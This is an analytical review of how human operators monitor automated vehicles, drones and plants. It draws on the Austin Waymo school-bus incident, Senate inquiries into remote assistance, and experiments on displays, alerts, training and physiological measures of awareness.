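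The Tempe crash is evidence about how people monitor automation, but not about the effects of being far from the vehicle. The driver could see the road through the windscreen, hear and feel the car, and reach the brake pedal, so a narrow camera view or a slow radio link can't explain what happened. The crash fits the experiments in which people checked reliable automation less often, but it doesn't show how much the automation's past reliability contributed. The phone was a strong distraction, and people also look at phones while driving manually.

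### A question from a stopped car in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, based mostly on video.

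An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, only one of them a Waymo, and none crashed.

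The remote assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave it. Its account does not cover what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it, or how long the assistant had been working. To explain the answer fully, investigators would need to know whether the assistant had live video, whether the video showed the lights and stop arms, and whether the prompt allowed any answer besides yes and no.

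In the news article *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) writes that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, and the car might have sent the question anyway.

The board's account was still preliminary in September 2026, and no final report seems to have appeared since. According to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*, a spokesperson said the final report would take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so the report may not come out until 2027 or early 2028. The board is also investigating another Austin incident, from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

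The problem with school buses is wider than one wrong answer. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software defect could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo had said it finished installing the fix in November 2025. But according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that federal regulators are now examining happened after that. In November 2026 the regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

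The car on East Oltorf Street also stopped and then drove on. The order of events suggests that it drove on because of the assistant's answer, but the software could have contributed too. The NTSB has not said how much weight the software gave the answer.

### Answering one question

A person who has watched a car for hours without incident has to notice when something needs attention. A closed question, which has a fixed set of possible answers, largely removes this difficulty. In Austin, the car had already stopped, and the prompt directed the assistant to the bus and its signals. The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor explanation for a wrong answer to such a question, although an assistant late in a shift may still be tired.

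The person answering joins late and may have missed the bus slowing down, its lights starting to flash and its arms swinging out. Answering a question about one bus should take less time than the tens of seconds people often needed in simulator studies, but a quick answer leaves little chance to notice anything the question doesn't cover.

An assistant who is asked only a closed factual question can also answer it without knowing what the car will do with the answer. If the assistant had been asked what the car should do, they would have had to think about the students and the law as well as the lights.

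In this case, wrongly saying that the signals are active makes a car wait for no reason, while wrongly saying that they are inactive may send it past children who are crossing the road. In signal detection terms, an assistant should therefore set a low criterion for "Yes" and say "No" only when almost certain. But an assistant who doesn't know what depends on the answer has no reason to be so careful. Closed questions generally carry this risk, though the NTSB's account doesn't show whether it played any part in Austin.

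Companies say the car provides a further check on the assistant's input. It can check a suggested path fairly easily, because its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. Checking a fact supplied by the assistant is harder. If the software requested help because it could not determine whether the signals were active, it had little basis for overruling the answer.

Remote staff may also have no opportunity to prevent an accident. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out from between stopped vehicles. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions a remote assistant only in its account of what followed the collision, when the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The case may reveal something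 about Waymo's software, but it isn't evidence that a remote operator lost track of the car.

### Drone accidents and changes of crew

Military drones have crashed far more often than aircraft with pilots on board. McCarley and Wickens cite accident rates that were several times higher, and in one comparison more than 30 times higher. These figures are over 20 years old. They count every kind of accident, including mechanical failures, so they don't show that the operators were unaware of what was happening.

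Among accidents related to human factors, mistakes in take-off and landing made up 67 per cent for the Hunter drone and 78 per cent for the Pioneer. Both drones had an external pilot, who stood by the runway and flew with a joystick. When the drone flew towards the pilot, pushing the stick to the right moved it to the pilot's left. Most of these accidents therefore happened while somebody was flying by hand and watching closely, so they provide little evidence about supervising an autopilot.

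Handovers between crews are also dangerous. A drone that can stay up for a day or more has to pass from one operator to another, and sometimes from one control station to another. In *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, published two months before the Nogales crash, Tvaryanas (2006) reports that several military drones had crashed during or because of such handovers. In some cases the crew taking over had set up their station incorrectly, and in others the new operator did not know enough about the state of the system.

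Few studies had examined drone handovers, so Tvaryanas drew on research into air traffic control. In an experiment reported in 1959, controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. This loss was about half as large if they had first shared control with the outgoing controller, or had watched and listened in. Because the experiment compared different ways of handing over, it is good evidence that people need time to build awareness.

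Accident records are harder to interpret. In one study of real air traffic control, mistakes were most common in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over, and nearly half came within the first 30. This pattern may reflect the length of turns rather than a greater risk just after taking over, because some turns end before a second half-hour begins. If mistakes were spread evenly, a quarter would come in the first half-hour of two-hour turns, and half would if turns lasted only one hour. Air Force Predator accidents involving operator error also tended to happen early in a duty period, and the same caution applies to them.

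Handing over less often also has a drawback, because operators become less attentive over a long shift. In a study of Predator operators cited by Tvaryanas, reaction times increased by 7 to 18 per cent over an eight-hour shift, and lapses of attention became more common. Ninety-two per cent of the operators reported moderate to total boredom. The study is some of the most direct evidence that boredom and fading attention affect working drone crews.

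Army drone operators preferred longer turns because they felt they followed the tactical situation better. If each handover causes five minutes of poor performance, changing crews every two hours would affect about 4 per cent of the flight, compared with 1 per cent for a change every eight hours. Whether the extra handovers are worthwhile depends on how much attention fades between them and whether crews can avoid handing over at a critical moment. Tvaryanas suggested changing operators after 6 to 10 hours, but also cited advice to keep continuous monitoring under four hours.

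### What companies told the Senate in 2026

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Their replies are self-reported, but they describe the work in unusual detail. The table combines them with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Delay is the time information takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

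| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
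| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

Nearly all these jobs are remote assistance. Aurora states in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its staff can't drive its trucks and only offer information or advice. Tesla is the main exception. As a last resort, its operators can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

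The delays are too short to matter much when an assistant is looking at a parked bus. Neumeier found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds made driving worse, but the people in that study were steering. Markey's report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The figures also leave out the time a person takes to read the request, look at the scene and reply. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds", which is probably many times longer than the transmission delay.

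About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one, but Waymo trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex incidents to staff in the United States. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and asks whether the assistant in the school bus case held a US licence. That assistant was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff overseas, though the general concern is reasonable because school bus rules differ between countries.

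Waymo would not disclose how many vehicles it allows per operator, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants wait in a pool for the next request, and Waymo says they do not continuously monitor any of the vehicles. Some of the cars will also be parked or charging, so this is not a supervision ratio like those in the simulator studies.

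The same figures show that assistants can't have been guiding the cars through most of their journeys. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so assistants had on average less than two minutes per ride, including the time they spent waiting for requests. The average doesn't show how rushed they were, because requests may bunch together when a storm or a power cut affects a whole city.

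This way of working avoids much of the boredom of watching a car that hardly ever needs help, but it relies on the software to detect when the car is in difficulty. If the software makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty, there may be no one watching who could notice. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Assistants may therefore often study a scene unnecessarily, and it would be worth testing whether this makes them less careful.

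Companies seem to have set some of the working conditions in response to the problems seen in the laboratory studies and at Tempe. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps phones out of reach. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. Aurora takes similar measures to limit distraction, but its 12-hour shifts are harder to defend. Tvaryanas cites several studies in which people on 12-hour shifts were more tired and performed worse than those on 8- or 10-hour shifts.

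### Why the cases can't show how often operators fail

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. Markey also asked them to describe every crash or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and the other four did not provide a list. Outsiders therefore do not know how many times remote staff have helped or how many times they have made a harmful mistake.

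Without both numbers, the Austin case is compatible with almost any error rate. One wrong answer in 100 questions about school buses would be alarming and one in 100,000 would be excellent, but the incident on East Oltorf Street would have looked the same either way. Even a low error rate can produce regular incidents in a large fleet. If assistants were right 99 per cent of the time about buses with active signals, and the fleet asked about 50 such buses a day, they would give a wrong "No" about once every two days on average.

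Counts of violations have the same weakness. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles in autumn 2025, but that count leaves out the buses for which Waymos stopped correctly. It also doesn't show whether Waymos did worse than human drivers. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo, so a comparison with ordinary traffic might reflect less badly on Waymo than the count alone does.

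At Nogales there is at least a partial record of failures that did not end in a crash. The consoles had locked up 16 times in four months without the loss of the drone. That count doesn't show whether pilots switched consoles each time, or whether they used the checklist when they did. The accident pilot's omission may have been exceptional, or pilots may often have skipped the checklist and moved the lever from memory, which would make the accident look more like a routine shortcut that finally went wrong.

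Dekker and Hollnagel's warning about hindsight applies here too. The lever at Nogales is an obvious thing to check now, but the pilot had a locked console and a falling aircraft, and had to work out which of many things was wrong. A remote assistant's answer is also easier to fault once everyone knows that the stop arms were out. Hindsight is less of a problem in judging the safety driver at Tempe, whose job was to watch the road whether or not anyone was on it.

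Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in one case in Austin, a vehicle acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant and illegally passed a bus that was loading children. Waymo says that it logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle, so it could find out how often this happens without new technology. It could count the questions, check a random sample of the answers and publish the error rate.

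## Trials of remedies

The assistant who wrongly answered "No" about a school bus might have needed a clearer picture, a better question or more knowledge of school buses. Each remedy assumes a different cause, so trying remedies also tests explanations. For example, adding missing information to the screen should help if operators lose track because they lack that information, but much less if they have stopped looking at the screen.

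A remedy can also work without removing the cause. Coffee helps a driver who slept badly, even though a lack of coffee didn't cause the tiredness. Trials are most informative when a remedy helps only in the situations where an explanation predicts it will.

### Terrain around the drone's video

Drury and colleagues had seen drone crews working from a narrow video picture with little indication of the surrounding area. They built a display that surrounded the video with a landscape drawn from stored terrain data and showed an outline of the drone from behind. Twelve employees of a technology company, who were not chosen for flying or search experience, watched a simulated drone search for lost hunters, once with the terrain and once without. They used a paper map to mark each hunter they saw.

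On a map about 250 millimetres wide, their marks were off by 54 millimetres on average with the terrain and 66 without it. They missed about three hunters either way. This is what the explanation predicts, because the terrain shows where the camera is pointing but doesn't make a hunter any easier to see.

However, this result depends partly on one participant, who marked no hunters with the plain video. The researchers counted each unmarked hunter as an error of 125 millimetres. Without that participant, the average gain falls from about 12.5 millimetres to 10 and is no longer statistically significant. People also remained unsure where the drone was in relation to the hunters. When asked whether they had always known, they gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 7 with the terrain and 2.7 without it.

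One participant found the drawn terrain distracting at first. A more serious drawback is that the display needs the drone's correct position. The Pioneer crew who filmed the wrong airstrip had lost track of where their drone was, and software working from a wrong position would have shown them a convincing ridge in the wrong place.

### Camera views and boxes in the fog

Remote assistants usually see roughly what a driver would see. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another view would be better. The 37 participants were ordinary drivers acting as remote assistants. An automated shuttle bus was waiting to turn left at a junction where the traffic signal had failed, and participants had to press a button to let the bus go when they found a gap in the oncoming traffic.

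Each person did this 24 times, with a driver's view, a view from above and behind the bus, or a view from directly overhead. Half the trials took place in fog. In half the trials, the screen also showed boxes, based on sensor data, around the road users that mattered.

| | Collisions per turn | Self-rated awareness (−14 to 46) | Mental demand (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, no boxes | 0.41 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
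| Fog, with boxes | 0.11 | 23.9 | 12.5 |
| Clear weather, with and without boxes | 0.11 | 25.6 | 10.5 |

The boxes removed nearly all the harm done by the fog. The SART awareness scores are weak evidence by themselves, but here the collisions support them. Visibility in the fog was 25 metres, which an oncoming car at 40 kilometres an hour covers in a little over two seconds. Without the boxes, even the most attentive person could not have seen whether a gap was long enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that operators need information they can't otherwise get, but much weaker evidence about information that is on the screen but that nobody looks at.

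Changing the camera view made little overall difference, significantly affecting only the time people took to decide, which averaged 24 seconds with one of the raised views and 27 with the other. But in fog without boxes, people had 0.23 collisions per turn with one raised view, 0.36 with the driver's view and 0.65 with the other raised view. The paper is inconsistent about which raised view was worse. Its results say it was the one from behind the bus, but its list of camera positions gives that name to a camera 30 metres up and pointing straight down, and it advises caution with the overhead view. A camera 30 metres up would show very little of the road when visibility is 25 metres, so the overhead view seems more likely to have been the worse one.

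The boxes also slowed people down, from 23 seconds to 28. Schrank and colleagues think people were probably being more careful, though the boxes may have given them more to take in. The researchers advise against setting time limits for remote assistants.

The experiment did not test boxes that left out a road user. The boxes depend on sensors, so a cyclist the sensors miss would have no box, and might be harder to notice among cars that have one. People supervising reliable automation tend to check it less, so after a few months an assistant might stop looking for road users without boxes. The experiment's twenty-four turns were too few to test this.

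### Displays that show the physics

Operators in nuclear control rooms mostly checked for problems they could imagine. Ecological displays are meant to help them notice problems they haven't imagined, by showing physical relations and limits directly. Suppose 50 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 48 flow out through the known pipes, but the level isn't rising. Two litres a second must be leaking. An ordinary diagram shows three normal-looking numbers in three places, and the operator has to think of comparing them. An ecological display would draw the flows so that the imbalance was visible.

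Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of the crews' own type of plant. They compared these displays with a computer version of the plant's old wall panels and with an improved version that added some graphics and small trend charts. Each crew worked through six scenarios, only three of which involved faults covered by plant procedures. An expert scored how well the operators carried out a solution worked out in advance.

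The ecological displays helped only in the minutes before the first alarm, in scenarios that no procedure covered. When the fault was familiar, the type of display made hardly any difference. This supports the idea that operators overlook unfamiliar problems because nothing prompts them to make the right comparison. But although the displays helped operators notice unfamiliar faults earlier, they did not help them deal with those faults after the alarm, contrary to what the theory behind the displays predicted.

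The displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the result is based on six turbine operators. The expert scored them live and could presumably see which displays they were using. The operators had about seven hours of training in the experiment but years of experience with conventional displays, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Operators rated their workload lower with both newer types of display than with the old one, even though the newer displays showed more information. The main drawback is that someone must analyse the physics of the system before designing the display. This is feasible for a drone, whose range depends on its battery and the wind, but harder for a car in a city, where designers cannot use physics to predict what a pedestrian will do next.

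### An amber border around a stopped car

The people in the Coventry experiment who watched three cars often handed over cars that didn't need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, used the same experiment to study an alert that showed how concerned people should be about each car. Each car's video had a coloured border, which was green while the car was moving and usually turned amber after it had stood still for ten seconds. Amber meant that the stop was probably temporary. Red meant that the car couldn't determine whether it would be able to move. The screen also showed a timer and a short message giving the reason for the stop.

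In each of the four 15-minute trials, Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one long stop at the end. They expected the 24 participants to miss more cars that needed help. Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the car needed help. The alert had therefore been reducing necessary interventions as well as unnecessary ones.

The alert apparently made people less willing to intervene, which in signal detection terms is a stricter criterion, but it did not clearly make them better at telling a stuck car from a waiting one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 stopped cars are stuck, and that the alert cuts needless interventions from 30 to 20 and correct ones from 9 to 8. There would be ten fewer needless interventions, but one more car would be left blocking the road.

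Bogg and Birrell think people feel a growing urge to act when a car stands still, and the alert calms them by suggesting that the car is handling the situation. The longer a stop lasted, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants couldn't see how far along the passengers were, and some asked for a camera inside the car. This suggests that missing information explains these interventions at least as much as an urge to act does.

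The main result also has a simpler possible explanation. Participants had learned that a green border meant the car was moving, so when a stationary car had a green border, the display was wrong and they had good reason to call for help. To test whether the amber border reassures people, researchers would have to compare it with a display that never changes colour.

The cars' messages had the strongest effect. When a car requested help, participants sent help 92 per cent of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Relying on the messages works well if they are correct, but if a car wrongly reports that it is waiting in traffic, most people will probably believe it.

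Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should send a message when all is well and none when its confidence is low. This is risky because the person supervising it would have to recognize a missing message as a warning. The student whose drone kept circling also had to notice that something had not happened, and the crews Norman describes got into trouble because their autopilot gave them no feedback.

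### Ten minutes by hand

If people miss failures because they have stopped expecting them, doing the automated job themselves for a while should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiment. Participants again did two tasks by hand for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault.

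During the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at catching failures in the routine that automated the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the task for ten minutes before handing it back to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been doing badly took it over. Afterwards, both groups caught significantly more failures than people whose engine task stayed automated throughout.

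The people who improved had the same displays and the same automation as before, so poor feedback can't be the whole explanation for the misses. Tiredness from continuous watching is also an unlikely cause, because the manual spell gave people three manual tasks instead of two, and so little rest. But the experiment doesn't show why the spell worked. It may have reminded people that engines develop faults, which would fit the SEEV model, or it may have given them back a feel for how the gauges behave. Giving some people a manual spell without any faults would help to separate these explanations.

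If people take manual control for ten minutes out of 90, the automation does nothing useful for 11 per cent of the time. Shorter, more frequent spells of manual control can take up more time. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* concerns five-minute spells after about 20 minutes of automation, which would take up a fifth of the working time. Rowan also found that workload stays raised for a while after a task switches between person and machine.

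Giving the task back only to the people who need it may be more efficient, but it requires a way to identify them. In the simulation, the experimenters could tell who had missed a failure because they had planned every one. A control centre doesn't know which faults both its software and its staff have missed, so it would have to insert false ones to test people.

Participants took back a monitoring task, so a closer equivalent for remote operators would be to turn off the automatic alerts for a few cars and have the operator find the stopped ones unaided, while the software keeps monitoring in the background. The remedy doesn't imply that operators should take turns at steering, since steering a car by video link may well be more dangerous than letting it drive itself.

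### Training people to monitor

Airlines have tried to train pilots to monitor better. In a review for NASA, *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) looked for evidence that such training works in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport. They found only a few strong studies of pilots.

One approach is to teach people where to look. In a 1999 project, Bellenkes used cues to guide trainees through an expert's pattern of glances. They flew no better, and they dropped the pattern when the cues stopped. Bellenkes then taught people who had never flown how an aircraft responds to its controls, and they did much better than the considerably more experienced pilots in the earlier experiments. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the result fits the rest of the review by Mumaw and colleagues, which found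 no evidence that anyone had successfully trained pilots' gaze directly.

Teaching people what to say also had limited results. In a 2011 study, Potter gave 11 helicopter pilots a web course on calling out as the aircraft neared its target altitude. In a simulator, they made more of the calls than 11 untrained pilots, but they overshot their target altitudes just as often and by as much. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that such training should not be judged by how many calls people make.

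Training people to understand what is happening worked better. A European project called ESSAI trained eight two-pilot airline crews to seek out information, work out what it meant and think ahead. The training used videos, a game and two simulator flights with a detailed discussion afterwards. Eight other crews had ordinary simulator training. Observers scored each crew on whether it noticed, understood and anticipated about 20 events in a test flight. The ESSAI crews improved and the others did not, although part of the difference arose because the other crews' pre-flight briefings got worse.

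Such training does not have to be expensive. In a study by Kearns, private pilots either flew practice scenarios on a simple simulator or watched videos of them and imagined that they were flying. Each group had 12 pilots and trained for 90 minutes. Both groups later scored much higher on SAGAT than 12 untrained pilots, and the imagined flights worked as well as the simulated ones. Neither kind of practice helped pilots manage their workload.

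The longest trial, at a regional airline, changed procedures as well as training. Crews in one fleet learned a routine for briefing each other, discussing the plan, speaking up about problems and resolving them. The airline wrote the steps into its normal procedures, including what each pilot would monitor and say. After a year, these pilots did better than those of another fleet on several parts of their simulator tests and of checks during ordinary flights, though the two fleets may have differed in other ways. When a larger airline tried the idea, crews who learned the routine separately from their normal procedures did worst, behind even crews with standard training. That suggests the procedures mattered as much as the lessons.

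These results support explanations based on poor mental models and poor communication, but they don't show how to keep attention from fading. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that nobody can stay fully attentive throughout a period of duty and that urging pilots to be vigilant won't work. The main drawback of training is the time it takes. Building the routine into the regional airline's procedures and testing it took four years, and a driverless car's software may change many times in that period.

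### Reading awareness from the body

A control centre could use many of these remedies more sparingly if it knew when an operator was losing track. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to detect this without questioning the operator. They fitted 31 people with sensors for eye movements, the brain's electrical activity and blood flow, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The participants managed four tasks in an aircraft simulation for 24 minutes. The simulation froze 12 times at unpredictable moments, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

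The researchers then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals, and tested them on data that they had held back. They measured accuracy as

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score)

A model that predicts every score perfectly gets 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average gets 0.

| What the model predicted | Q² with all six sensors | Q² with eye tracking and brain activity only |
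|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total awareness | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals clearly carry some information, but not much for judging one person at one moment. A Q² of 0.41 means the model's typical error is about 77% as large as the error from always predicting the average (√(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.77). Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not yet be accurate enough for real-time intervention.

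The accuracy would probably be lower for a new operator. Every participant contributed data for both building and testing the models. Because people differ in heart rate and brain activity as well as in how aware they are, a model could have done fairly well by recognising the person. The researchers checked that models trained on shuffled scores failed, but shuffling breaks the scores' link with the person as well as with awareness, so this check doesn't rule out that explanation. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring periods, about six minutes in all, which is a long time when a car needs help immediately.

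A false warning might take work away from an operator who was coping, and a false all-clear might leave a confused one in charge. The most useful sensor for predicting total awareness was an electrode cap that records brain activity, but the cap takes a long time to fit and works poorly when the wearer moves. Even an accurate prediction would not show why awareness had fallen or which remedy to use.

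### Working operators and full shifts

None of these trials followed remote operators through full shifts. The hunter searches lasted about 13 minutes, and each turn in the study by Schrank and colleagues lasted only a minute or two. Schrank and colleagues also note that barely any professional remote operators are available as participants.

The ecological displays had a better test, with licensed nuclear operators in a simulator, but each scenario lasted less than an hour and the operators knew something would go wrong. The ESSAI crews were working airline pilots, also in a simulator. Only the regional airline's briefing routine went into daily use, on ordinary flights for a year. Even then, the airline judged the pilots by tests and check flights, when they knew they were being watched.

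This matters more for some remedies than for others. Boxes in fog show operators things they couldn't otherwise see, so they should still help in the seventh hour of a shift if they are accurate. The effect of a colour alert or a spell of manual control depends on what people expect, which may change over months of use.

Companies that run large fleets could do the missing trials. If remote assistants get 1 per cent of their answers wrong and a new display would halve that rate, researchers would need to check about 4,700 answers with each display to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. By comparison, the 37 people in the German study made a total of 888 decisions.
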